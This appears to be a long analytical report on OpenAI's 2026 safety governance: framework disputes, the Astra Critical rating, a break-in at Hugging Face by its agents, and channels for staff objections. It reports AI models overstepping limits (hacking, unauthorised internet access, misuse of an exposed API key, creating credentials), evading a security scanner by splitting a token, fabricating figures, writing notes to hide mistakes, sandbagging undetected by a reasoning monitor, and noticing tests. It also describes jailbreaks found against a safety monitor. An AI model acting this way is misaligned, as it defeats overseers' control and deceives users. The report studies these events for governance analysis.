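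The *Financial Times* also found gaps in what OpenAI tested. The company had committed to specialised tests for misuse, which can involve fine-tuning a model on custom data to see how dangerous it could become, but had done this only with older, less capable models. It also tested checkpoints, intermediate versions of a model still in development. A former technical employee called this bad practice.

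OpenAI replied that automation had made its testing more efficient and that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models. It said no standard required tests such as fine-tuning, and that it followed best practices and documented them openly. Johannes Heidecke, who led its safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

Both sides could be largely right. A company can run an automated test on a new model in far less time than it took to develop the test. But automation does little to shorten a laboratory study or replace long hands-on use, and the warning about GPT-4o came from hands-on use. A tester with three days may notice something odd but not have time to find out why. The decision-maker then has to weigh a vague objection against precise scores.

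OpenAI can relieve some of this pressure by testing its safeguards before the final model is ready. For GPT-5.3-Codex, testers started two months before the launch, using earlier models, and spent more than 3,500 hours attacking a monitor meant to block dangerous requests. Early testing works for protections that carry over from one model to the next, but it cannot show how the new model will behave.

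### GPT-5.3-Codex and the missing safeguards

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex on 5 February 2026. In a post reported by Fortune, Altman said it was the company's first model to be treated as High in cybersecurity. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) reports that the model was also the first to pass the thresholds on all three of the company's hacking tests. In the most realistic test, an attack on a simulated network from start to finish, it succeeded at least once in 12 of 15 scenarios, compared with 8 for its predecessor. In one scenario it set off security alerts, found a key in a log file, and used the key to delete the alerts. OpenAI was not certain that the model had reached High, but treated it as High because it could not rule that out.

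Testers who attacked OpenAI's monitor found six universal jailbreaks, and the UK AI Security Institute developed another in about ten hours. OpenAI judged that the six were "not blocking" and said it would fix them. It argued that the monitor was only one layer of protection and that users who got past it could still be detected and lose access. This argument is reasonable, but OpenAI did not say what kind or number of jailbreaks would have stopped the launch.

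The public dispute was about a different safeguard, meant to protect OpenAI from the model itself. A model that is good at hacking might be able to get around the controls OpenAI places on it when staff use it. OpenAI had been monitoring internal use for five months, but the system reviewed activity afterwards and could not intervene. The company acknowledged that this monitoring would not be adequate for a Safeguards Report on the risks of internal deployment.

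OpenAI said in the system card that it had recently realised its framework was ambiguous. The framework could seem to require misalignment safeguards before large-scale internal use of any model rated High in cybersecurity. OpenAI said it had meant to require them only if the model also had *long-range autonomy*, the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as a whole cyberattack, without human direction. It said it had no evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex had this ability.

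*OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, had accused OpenAI of breaking its own commitments. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said the wording did not look ambiguous to him. Since January, a California law, SB 53, had required large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish, so a breach could lead to fines. OpenAI said it was confident it had complied, and that its experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed that the model had not shown long-range autonomy.

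### What the wording supports

The disputed rule is in a table in the Preparedness Framework. For each level of ability, the table has separate columns for the threshold, the risk, and the safeguards. For the High level in cybersecurity, the safeguards column calls for "safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment" for large-scale internal deployment, with no condition about autonomy. The autonomy condition is in the risk column, where a passage about models that could escape OpenAI's controls begins "In conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability".

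OpenAI's reading fits the purpose of the rule. The last column is headed "Risk-specific safeguard guidelines", so it is natural to match each safeguard with a risk in the column beside it. The misalignment safeguards match the passage about escape, and OpenAI tied that risk to long-range autonomy. OpenAI also generally chooses safeguards by starting from the ways harm could happen.

The framework's wording favors the critics. OpenAI linked each set of safeguards to a capability threshold, and autonomy is not part of the High threshold for cybersecurity. In a separate table of abilities it was still studying, OpenAI proposed a misalignment report for models with long-range autonomy that reach High in any category. If the cybersecurity rule also applied only to models with long-range autonomy, it would add little to that proposal. AI Lab Watch read the framework the same way as the critics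 in April 2025, when no launch depended on the answer, and took cybersecurity to be the only category that triggered these safeguards.

OpenAI might have been able to comply even under the critics' reading by arguing in a Safeguards Report that the model cannot carry out tasks alone, an argument the framework allows. The readings therefore differ in practice mainly over the burden of proof. Under the critics' reading, OpenAI must show that a model lacks autonomy before staff use it widely, whereas under its own reading it need not add the safeguards until it concludes that the model has that autonomy.

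The evidence on autonomy was mixed. OpenAI admitted that it had no robust test for autonomy and relied on proxies. Irregular, a security company, found that the model solved none of the challenges in a test of planning and carrying out multi-stage attacks. In other tests, the model sometimes gave up or asked for hints, even though it had been instructed not to. But testers at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found that it was still making progress on difficult tasks after tens of hours. OpenAI also wrote that the simulated network attacks suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy".

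OpenAI treated the model as High in cybersecurity because it could not rule that out, but it treated the model as lacking long-range autonomy even though it had no reliable way to rule that out either. The cybersecurity decision activated safeguards that OpenAI had spent months preparing. Treating the model as capable of long-range autonomy would have required safeguards that OpenAI was still building for its own staff's use of the model.

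OpenAI also had time to clarify the rule earlier. In November 2025, it predicted in the GPT-5.1-Codex-Max system card that its models would reach High in cybersecurity "in the near future". Under the framework, the Safety Advisory Group reviews proposed amendments and makes a recommendation to leadership, which decides. If OpenAI had amended the rule then, outsiders could have debated the change before a product depended on it. Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard shortly before a launch through a formal amendment that its board approved, whereas OpenAI explained its narrower reading in a note published with the model.

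### What followed the dispute

The California Attorney General's office would not confirm or deny whether it was investigating. The question came up again in July, after OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test. Nolan (2026) wrote in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has*... that the models had reportedly worked independently for days, which seemed to meet the condition OpenAI had set in February. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, asked where the safeguards were now.

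The break-in was close to the danger described in the framework's risk column, a capable model getting past the controls meant to contain it. It does not prove that GPT-5.3-Codex had long-range autonomy, because the models involved were newer, and it is unclear whether a test of a research model counts as large-scale internal deployment. Under its narrower reading of the framework, OpenAI had no duty to prepare for this danger until it decided that a model was autonomous enough, and it lacked a good test for deciding that.

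OpenAI has since changed its practice and its position on the law. In August it asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. The July break-in had not triggered any disclosure rule. In November OpenAI described a safety review that models now need before staff use them, which makes the February argument less important. The company does not appear to have published the clearer wording it promised in February.

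### Delays and refusals

Developers do sometimes hold a model back because of the evidence, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI also paused staff access to its long-running model after several failures, including the unauthorised post on GitHub.

In another of these failures, the model tried to retrieve other systems' private solutions to a problem. A security scanner blocked its first attempt because it detected an authentication token, which works like a password. To hide the token from the scanner, the model then split it into two disguised pieces and rejoined them later. Before restoring access, OpenAI tested its new safeguards by replaying a small set of tasks in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low severity.

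The case for a pause was easier to make here than with GPT-4o. Staff could point to specific things the model had done, so they didn't have to defend an impression against good test scores. Only a limited group had access, and no customers were waiting for the model. OpenAI accepted larger delays in August, when, according to its announcement, it stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on models intended for release and put its largest planned training run on hold.

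Companies seldom disclose that reviewers stopped a launch. A released model usually comes with a system card, but a model that reviewers stop may never have a public document or even a public name. The two delays that OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee requested became public through its chair's testimony in a lawsuit. The known cases therefore cannot show how often reviewers succeed in stopping or delaying a release. They probably include too many failures of review, because users notice a bad release but not one that never happened. They may also make companies look more cautious than they are, because a company can announce the delays that reflect well on it and keep quiet about the objections it overruled.

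## What happened when a model reached OpenAI's highest risk level?

GPT-6 Astra was the first model that OpenAI rated Critical, the highest level in its Preparedness Framework. The company announced the rating on 1 September 2026 and began releasing the model two days later. OpenAI's own rule required it to stop developing a Critical model until it had worked out what would make one safe enough. But it stopped only some of the work and continued the rest while it drew up the safety requirements.

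### What OpenAI had promised

In cybersecurity, a model reaches Critical if it can find previously unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-defended, important systems and turn them into working attacks without human help. It also reaches Critical if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target, given only a general goal. OpenAI feared that such a model would let one person hack military or industrial systems, or OpenAI itself.

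At that level, the rule required OpenAI to "halt further development" until it had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. The framework seems to mean that OpenAI should also put those safeguards in place before resuming, because they must protect development itself. The word "specified" leaves this unclear, since a company can specify a safeguard just by writing it down.

When OpenAI published the framework in April 2025, it described a standard for High models but not for Critical ones. AI Lab Watch pointed out at the time that the company had not yet worked out how it would respond to Critical models. OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached that level. One did about sixteen months after the framework was published.

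### The break-in at Hugging Face

Before the break-in by OpenAI's models in July 2026, staff saw warning signs that they did not pass on or did not understand. OpenAI described the sequence of events in a technical report on 26 August. In May, an internal team saw an agent exchanging messages with other agents, and saw agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert, which responders traced to a cybersecurity evaluation. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. On 5 July, responders found that agents had taken control of an internal service. They shut it down and added protections, and the evaluations resumed on 7 July.

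The models broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own network on 19 July, connected it to the break-in the next day, and told the public on 21 July.

In this account, on-call staff and incident responders made the early decisions, and the leaders responsible for incident response did not understand the agents' messages. Several groups each had part of the evidence, but nobody with the authority to halt the programme seems to have had all of it. OpenAI has since promised to clarify who can pause an activity during such an incident and who can approve restarting it, which suggests this was unclear before. The outside review OpenAI commissioned covered only 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), so it left out the decision of 27 June.

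In its first public statement after the break-in, OpenAI (2026) said it was regularly briefing its Safety and Security Committee (SSC) on new controls. It later said the committee was overseeing the full review. It also promised to take the findings to the SSC and the Safety Advisory Group (SAG). The technical report confirms that the investigation and repairs went through the company's safety governance processes, but does not give either body's conclusions.

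Within days, outside experts argued that the models had crossed the Critical threshold. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project told Nolan that a plain reading of the threshold supported this, since the models had worked independently over a weekend and combined several unknown flaws. He also saw how OpenAI might disagree, because the phrase "all severity levels" could require deeper control of a computer than the models had needed at Hugging Face. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network said that if the models had not reached Critical, OpenAI had to explain how the threshold worked.

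OpenAI did not answer Nolan's questions about the rating. It had already deactivated and encrypted the research model that carried out most of the attack, which in effect halted work on that model. But OpenAI has not published a rating for it, and it called Astra the first model it designated Critical, which implies that the research model never received that rating. If OpenAI had rated the research model Critical in July, it would have had to say then what a Critical standard was.

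### "Cannot rule out"

On the night of 6 August, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical abilities in Astra, a different model that was still in development. OpenAI based this conclusion on a few days of internal evaluations and on expert assessments, according to its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published the next day. Astra was not involved in the attack on Hugging Face. But a model from the same family had created an administrator credential inside OpenAI's systems on 19 July, during a separate test, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

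OpenAI tightened the isolation of its test environments, encrypted the model's weights, and began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent, including in training. It paused any internal work on Astra that did not yet meet the new requirements. A White House official told Axios that the company had volunteered its plans to delay the release (*Exclusive: OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026).

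OpenAI took a less complete precaution with Astra than it had with ChatGPT agent. When it could not rule out that ChatGPT agent had reached High, it applied everything that a High rating required. With Astra, it applied stricter controls but did not halt all development. OpenAI can defend this under the framework's wording, which requires a halt when a model has reached Critical but only extra safeguards during development when OpenAI forecasts that it will. OpenAI also decides when a provisional finding becomes firm and therefore requires a halt. It made the finding firm 26 days later, when it considered the safeguards ready.

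### What stopped, and for how long

On 18 August, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the framework and described how it had slowed down. Much of the slowdown was already over by then, and it consisted of several separate stoppages:

- Right after the July incident, OpenAI stopped frontier models in its research clusters from running code or using tools that could reach the internet. It soon restored a more limited way to run code, then cleared the remaining work case by case.
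- For two weeks, it paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release, including some of Astra's training.
- It held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run, which was for future versions of Astra, until 28 August.
- It kept a significant number of other jobs involving Astra or cybersecurity on hold until they met the new security requirements. Some small experimental runs were still waiting on 1 September.

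OpenAI gave no exact dates for the two-week pause. In August it cited both the break-in and the early evidence about Astra as reasons for slowing down, but on 1 September it linked the pause to the break-in. The pause may therefore have begun before anyone suspected that Astra was Critical. If so, it was a response to a security failure and not the halt the framework calls for.

OpenAI wrote that the stoppages caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". It estimated that the new monitoring added about 20 percent to the computing needed to run the models it covered. When the most serious type of alert goes off, staff have 30 minutes to show that it is false. If they can't, they should pause the activity. Outsiders cannot tell how long the release was delayed, because OpenAI had not announced a date for it.

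OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, presented the slowdown as keeping a promise. In a post quoted by Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), he wrote that OpenAI had always said it would act if abilities were "outstripping the pace of safety and alignment".

The restart on 28 August is harder to reconcile with the framework. OpenAI restarted the run, which was meant to produce Astra's successors, after saying that Astra might be Critical and four days before confirming it. The company said that new safety and security requirements were in place, but not whether they amounted to the missing Critical standard.

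### The rating

Strong evidence supported the rating, though not every result did. Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, a public test of turning known software flaws into attacks, but OpenAI suspected that the model had seen some of the answers in training. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that in one task, the model failed to use the flaw it had been given and instead used a different one it recalled from memory. The company therefore built a new test from 20 serious flaws that had become public only after the model's training data ended. On this test, Astra far outperformed its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and found two previously unknown flaws.

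OpenAI's own experts then had Astra attack a widely used browser and the core of an operating system. They supervised the model but were not allowed to give it ideas. Astra broke through the browser's protections after 29 hours, but the experts found that the copy it had attacked lacked some of the public version's defences. They asked the model to try the public version, and it succeeded after another 12 hours. It took over the operating system within 12 hours.

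In separate tests by the security company Irregular, Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. But Astra solved none of the seven hardest, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target.

OpenAI could have used Irregular's result to argue for a lower rating, because the threshold requires success against "many" hardened systems and the company's experts had described two. OpenAI chose the higher rating anyway. In February, by contrast, it had adopted the less demanding reading of its framework for GPT-5.3-Codex. But by September a Critical rating was much less disruptive than it would have been on 7 August. OpenAI announced in the same post that it now had safeguards good enough for release.

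### The release

OpenAI released Astra on 3 September to a limited set of organisations in Daybreak Access, its programme for vetted security work. Paying ChatGPT users and programmers were to get it "in the coming days", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

Customers get different abilities depending on their level of access. In its standard form, Astra completed 2.4 percent of requests to write a demonstration attack, which defenders use to check whether a flaw is dangerous. With the permissions of Daybreak Blue, an access level for vetted defenders, it completed 92 percent. OpenAI first offered the advanced abilities to a small group of testers and planned to extend them through Daybreak Blue later.

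To show that the standard version was safe enough, OpenAI needed evidence about both misuse by malicious users and the model's own conduct. It reported that Astra refused 91.5 percent of a set of cybersecurity requests designed to trick it, up from 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. To test conduct, OpenAI recreated conditions like those of the July break-in, giving the models very hard tasks and a tempting opportunity to attack the surrounding systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual safeguards, tried this in 56 percent of tests, while Astra never did.

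A test with no failures does not prove that a model cannot fail, and Astra may sometimes have detected that it was being tested. When OpenAI replayed real coding work, Astra's reasoning showed signs of this in about 9 percent of cases, compared with under 3 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. On 9 September, six days after the release, OpenAI added a warning to the system card that the absence of failures did not establish that the model was reliable across settings. The executives who approved the launch may have had the same warning in their internal report.

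OpenAI's monitors read a model's reasoning, and Astra was better than its predecessor at controlling what it wrote there. In one test, OpenAI told Astra to do badly on questions about dangerous knowledge and to hide that it was doing so. A monitor that read only the reasoning caught fewer than 11 percent of cases, compared with nearly all cases for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably catch a model that was covertly underperforming.

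Other evidence was reassuring. In another test, a monitor that also saw the model's actions caught every attack, and Astra broke safety restrictions less often than GPT-5.6 Sol overall. OpenAI noted that the worrying results came largely from tests in which it had told the model to evade monitoring. Even so, the company released its most capable model while one of its protections was getting weaker. Accepting the remaining risk was a judgement, and others with the same results could have decided to wait.

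### Who made each decision

| Date (2026) | Decision | Who made it, according to OpenAI | Recorded role of SAG or the SSC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 June | Let the cybersecurity evaluation continue | On-call staff | None |
| July | Tighten controls after the break-in | Not named | SSC received regular briefings |
| 7 August | Treat Astra as possibly Critical and pause some work | Not named | None |
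| 18 August | Keep the largest run on hold and rewrite the framework | Not named | None |
| 28 August | Restart the largest run | Not named | None |
| 1 September | Rate Astra Critical | Not named | None |
| 3 September | Release Astra | OpenAI leadership | SAG made a recommendation |

The last column covers only what OpenAI wrote about each decision, so SAG and the SSC may have taken part even where it says "none". SAG probably took part in the Critical rating, because the framework gives it that task. But OpenAI wrote that "we" believed Astra met the threshold, so a reader cannot tell whether SAG reached that view on 7 August or 1 September, or whether anyone objected.

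The release is better documented. OpenAI wrote that an internal Safeguards Report had informed both SAG's recommendation and the leadership's determination that the safeguards were sufficient. This at least shows that the company followed the process in its framework. The passage does not mention the SSC.

### Did OpenAI keep its commitment?

There is a good case that the process worked. Worrying test results led within days to a public warning and limits on work OpenAI wanted to do. The company delayed its best model and held back its largest run while its competitors carried on. Anthropic, which in February had dropped its own promise to pause, said in mid-August that it did not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its latest risk report.

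The case against OpenAI's handling of the release is that it had no Critical standard when it needed one. It drew up the requirements in August for a model it had already built and wanted to sell, and then judged that the model met them. Amelia Glaese, a vice president of research, told reporters that the requirements "vary with the level of risk that we see", as quoted in eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). Varying them this way is sensible engineering, but it doesn't tell anyone in advance which safeguards would be inadequate. OpenAI had expected to make the update before reaching Critical, but did not do so in time. On 28 September, more than three weeks after the release, it was still "working on a framework to codify these practices", though by November it had introduced safety reviews at each stage of a model's life.

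Many of the measures that OpenAI added in August were ordinary ones, such as cutting test environments off from the internet, encrypting the weights and monitoring models whenever they used tools. The company could have listed these as a minimum in 2025 and added to them as it learned more. OpenAI could reply, with some truth, that nobody can write good safeguards for abilities that no model has yet shown. The July break-in revealed which controls failed, and a standard written in April 2025 might not have covered them.

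Whether OpenAI broke the literal terms of its commitment depends on when the requirement to halt took effect. If it took effect on 7 August, OpenAI probably broke it, because some of Astra's training continued before the company had said what a Critical standard was. If it took effect only on 1 September, OpenAI can say that it had specified the safeguards by then, but it also chose that date. The pause is good evidence that OpenAI will make real sacrifices for safety, but weaker evidence that the framework could have prevented Astra's release, since the company set both the requirements and the timing.

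### One team or several?

The dispute over the Preparedness team is about who inside OpenAI should make such a finding. The *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July and that senior staff in other teams had taken over its work, divided by subject. OpenAI denies disbanding the team. It told The Next Web that research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement all reported to its head of safety, Saachi Jain (*OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, 2026).

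Both accounts describe separate leaders for separate subjects, and they differ mainly over whether this arrangement still counts as a team. The *Financial Times* has not withdrawn its report. Dylan Scandinaro, who had run preparedness since February, stayed at OpenAI to work on the implications of AI that improves itself.

Experts placed in other teams see a model earlier and know its weaknesses better than a separate group that waits for a report. The Next Web noted that a central team can also become a place where warnings are filed and forgotten. Having a central team was not enough in May and June, when the Preparedness team still existed but staff missed the signs of what was coming.

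The drawback is that nobody may consider the separate risks together. In the July incident, the models combined skill at hacking with a willingness to ignore restrictions, so a cybersecurity specialist would have seen only part of the problem. OpenAI found that the agents' behaviour did not fit neatly into its existing categories of safety and security incidents, and it decided to centralise its incident response. The argument for centralising also applies to rating a model's risk before an incident happens.

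It would probably be better to keep the experts close to the models and have a small central group combine their findings. That group would need to be able to take a rating straight to SAG without first persuading the executives who want to release the model. Jain, the head of safety, could lead the group, but now works within a research organisation whose main job is to build better models.

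## How can staff object or report a breach?

Staff who disagree with a release can argue against it before the decision, report that the company has broken its own rules, or tell somebody outside. Each option is riskier than the one before. Companies say they welcome objections in meetings, and the law protects some reports to regulators, but an employee who takes a concern to a journalist or an independent researcher may be breaking a confidentiality agreement.

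### Objecting before the decision

OpenAI wants staff to raise most safety concerns in the course of their work, for example in launch meetings. Under the Raising Concerns Policy (OpenAI, 2026), published on 12 January, staff who feel uncomfortable doing that or think nobody is dealing with the problem can go to the Compliance team or use the Integrity Line. The line takes anonymous reports, and Compliance can ask follow-up questions without learning who sent them.

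Compliance then discusses the concern with experts in the subject and checks whether the right people are making the decision "based on sufficient information". It does not rule on whether their decision is right. It can leave the matter with the decision-makers or take it to senior leadership, the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) or the board's Safety and Security Committee (SSC).

OpenAI's new policy improves on the previous one (OpenAI, 2024), which was in force when the company launched the sycophantic GPT-4o update. Under the old policy, concerns about launches went to the teams responsible for the subject, so a tester who thought the model felt off would probably have been sent back to the people running the launch. The new policy lists gaps in launch processes among the concerns staff can escalate. The same tester could now ask Compliance to take the matter to the Safety Advisory Group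 (SAG), even though sycophancy falls outside the Preparedness Framework.

OpenAI sets no deadline for dealing with a safety concern, and the policy does not delay a launch while Compliance looks into one. If testers have only a few days with a model, OpenAI may release it before SAG hears about the concern.

An objector also needs to know what the decision-makers have read. Under the OpenAI framework, any employee can ask for a summary of the test results and of SAG's recommendation, with limits for highly sensitive information. An engineer who has seen a test fail can check whether the failure appears in the summary. But OpenAI does not promise to provide the summary before the launch, so it may be more useful for a complaint afterwards.

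In the policy, OpenAI also asks staff who disagree with a decision to consider whether it was made in good faith, with sound reasoning and after real debate. If it was, OpenAI says, disagreement alone does not mean that something has gone wrong. That is fair, since a company could never release anything if every objection counted as a failure. But an employee who was not present for the debate may be unable to judge how good it was.

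### Reporting that the company broke its rules

OpenAI treats a report differently depending on whether it counts as misconduct or as a safety concern.

| | Misconduct | AI safety concern |
|---|---|---|
| Example | Intentional violation of a safety policy | Noncompliance with the Preparedness Framework |
| Who handles it | Usually Compliance, Employee Relations or a security team, after a check for conflicts of interest | Compliance, with subject experts |
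| Can it be anonymous? | Yes | Yes |
| First reply | Within two business days, as an aim | No deadline |
| What happens | Interviews, document checks and a finding on whether someone broke a rule | A review that OpenAI does not consider a formal investigation |
| Who else may hear of it | The manager who decides on discipline; in serious cases, the board's Audit Committee | Senior leadership, SAG or the SSC, if Compliance escalates it |
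| What the reporter learns | An update within 30 days in normal circumstances, then the outcome as far as privacy allows | That the review has ended, and the outcome "to the extent appropriate" |

Suppose an employee discovers that a team skipped a required test. The employee can expect an investigation if the team did it on purpose, but a more informal review by Compliance if it was an oversight, even though the risk from the untested model is the same. The employee may not know which it was, and the surest way to get an investigation is to accuse colleagues of skipping the test deliberately.

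The Preparedness Framework is stricter on this point than the Raising Concerns Policy. In it, OpenAI promises to track and "appropriately investigate" any reported breach of the framework, and to correct any it confirms. The two documents are hard to reconcile, and an employee could reasonably cite the framework to ask for more than the policy offers.

Anthropic has a noncompliance and anti-retaliation policy for breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). Version 2.2 of the RSP let staff report a suspected breach anonymously to the Responsible Scaling Officer, and called for a way to take the report to a director if it concerned the officer's own conduct. The officer had to report substantial cases to the board regularly. Anthropic updated the noncompliance policy in February 2026 and published the new version in March. The update added more reporting channels and a way for staff to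 ask informally whether something might be a breach.

Informal inquiries are useful because safety frameworks are often ambiguous, as the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex showed. An employee who is unsure what a rule means may want an answer before accusing anyone. OpenAI tells staff to report possible misconduct even if they are unsure, but many people are more willing to ask a question than to file a report.

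A company can also look for breaches itself. In October 2024, Anthropic published a list of cases in which it had fallen short of the first version of its policy. It had finished one round of evaluations three days late, and in some tests it had not used basic elicitation techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. Anthropic judged that the lapses posed minimal risk and concluded that it needed to track its compliance better. Admitting small breaches does a company little harm, and it shows staff that pointing one out is normal.

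### What California's law adds

These policies are promises by an employer. AIWI, an organisation that supports whistleblowers in AI companies, warns that such promises are not legally enforceable unless they explicitly create rights and the employment contract does not disclaim them. Most American technology companies employ staff "at will", which means either side can end the job at any time for almost any reason.

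California's SB 53 gives legal protection to employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, such as a death or injury caused by loss of control over a model. A safety researcher would normally qualify, but a salesperson who learned of the same risk probably would not.

The law covers evidence that the developer has violated SB 53, for example by breaking its own published safety framework. It also covers evidence that the developer's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety because of a catastrophic risk. The employee needs reasonable cause to believe this but does not have to be right. The danger does not have to involve anything illegal, which matters because AI companies can lawfully do many dangerous things.

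A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework uses a much higher threshold of thousands of casualties, so a danger too small for the framework can still qualify. The definition would still exclude many ordinary safety concerns. For example, someone worried about flattery in GPT-4o would have struggled to show a specific danger on that scale.

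Protected staff can take their information to California's Attorney General, to a federal authority, to a manager with authority over them, or to a colleague in a protected role with the power to investigate or fix the problem. The developer may not punish them for it or use a contract to stop them. If an employee sues and shows that the report contributed to a dismissal, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway for legitimate reasons. This demanding standard helps employees because an employer can nearly always find some other fault to cite.

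Large developers must also run an internal channel for anonymous reports from these staff. They must send the reporter a monthly update on the investigation and any action taken. At least once a quarter, they must share the reports and responses with officers and directors. If a report accuses an officer or director of wrongdoing, the company must not share that report or its response with that person.

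For covered reports, this fills two gaps in OpenAI's own procedure for safety concerns. The reporter gets an update every month, and the directors learn of the report even if Compliance would not have escalated it to them. But a quarter is long compared with a launch schedule, so the directors may learn of a concern only after the model is public.

An employee's protection can also depend on which document the company has breached. OpenAI designates its *Frontier Governance Framework* as the one SB 53 requires, and says that its Preparedness Framework sometimes goes beyond the law. Breaking a promise made only in the Preparedness Framework may therefore not violate SB 53. An employee who reports such a breach may have to rely on the other kind of protected information and show a catastrophic danger.

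### Telling people outside the company

Under OpenAI's policy, staff are always free to report concerns to an outside authority without notifying the company first. The authorities it lists include the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), Congress and the California Attorney General's hotline. The authority decides what happens next, and the person who reported may hear little about it. The Attorney General's office may not even confirm that it is investigating, as was the case with GPT-5.3-Codex.

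Staff are less free to take concerns to journalists or independent researchers, because the same policy lists unauthorised disclosure to third parties, including leaks to the media, as misconduct. In the post that introduced the policy, OpenAI (2026) distinguished raising concerns from revealing trade secrets, which current and former staff may do only in legally protected disclosures. Staff in the European Union are somewhat freer to go public. According to an appendix, EU law may protect someone who does so after an internal or official report has led to no appropriate action in time, or who reasonably believes there is an imminent danger to the public.

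Companies used to restrict their staff more. In May 2024, after public criticism, OpenAI stopped including clauses in new contracts that barred former employees from disparaging the company, and released most former staff from existing ones. Anthropic also dropped such clauses from its standard agreements, according to AIWI. In July 2024, whistleblowers complained to the SEC that OpenAI's agreements illegally discouraged staff from contacting regulators.

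### Publishing what a model did

Since September 2026, OpenAI staff have also been able to ask the company to make a model's misbehaviour public. The scheme followed the disclosure that researchers led by a group called the Nightingale Collective had found about 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on a dormant German wiki for software developers. The next day, OpenAI acknowledged that it had not disclosed the episode and promised rules for reporting such cases, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). Gizmodo reported that two anonymous people had told Reuters the company had known for weeks. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had discouraged an investigation.

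OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, published on 16 September, lets any employee flag a case for the safety and alignment teams to investigate and consider publishing. The teams then classify the case as ready to disclose or as needing a small or large investigation. A case doesn't need to be part of a pattern, and OpenAI can publish it before it fully understands the behaviour or has a fix. If people disagree about publication, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group decides, according to 日本時事新聞.

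The six reports that came with the rules show the kinds of behavior this can reveal. In one, a user asked a model for revenue figures for a county in California. The model found an exposed API key, a kind of password for software, in a public code repository and used it without permission. When it still could not get the figures, it made them up and attributed them to the source the user had named. Another report covered the notes that models write so they can continue a long task later. During training, many copies of GPT-5.6 Sol wrote notes that included instructions to hide mistakes from the user.

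An employee who nominates a case like this is reporting on a model, which is easier than accusing a colleague. Publication also lets outside researchers see the evidence without a leak. But the scheme is voluntary, and OpenAI warns that the reports are not a complete list of known problems and cannot show how often models misbehave. None of the first six reports needed a large investigation. OpenAI can take longer over cases that involve other companies, or postpone them for security reasons, and these delayed cases are likely to include some of the most serious.

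An employee who is refused can take the matter to OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group (SAG). But SAG's members are OpenAI leaders appointed by other leaders, so an employee who thinks the company is hiding something embarrassing may not see the group as neutral.

### The dismissals of October 2026

On 1 October, two weeks after OpenAI published these rules, news broke that it had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the investigation into the break-in at Hugging Face, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR, the outside evaluator OpenAI had asked to examine the incident. Wang was a programme manager on the safety team.

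OpenAI first said its investigation had confirmed that the three researchers "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", according to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that the company later said each had violated its policies more than once, and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. In an internal memo, a research leader told staff that OpenAI does not dismiss people for raising concerns.

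The researchers gave a different account, and each described a different reason. Korbak was told, only orally, that the problem was how he had communicated with METR. He replied that talking to METR was his job. Balesni was told that OpenAI no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations, which he took to imply that he had leaked intellectual property. He denied leaking any, and believes OpenAI dismissed the three "for prioritizing safety over the near-term interests of OpenAI", as quoted in ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

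Wang's case concerned her access to an executive's email, which she had been given for recruiting. In their letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies, Korbak and colleagues wrote that she had asked the IT department to remove the access when she no longer needed it, but it had not. She then opened a sensitive email by accident and told the executive within minutes. The three also denied being the source of an article in *The Information* on 1 September about whether OpenAI could still monitor its Astra models.

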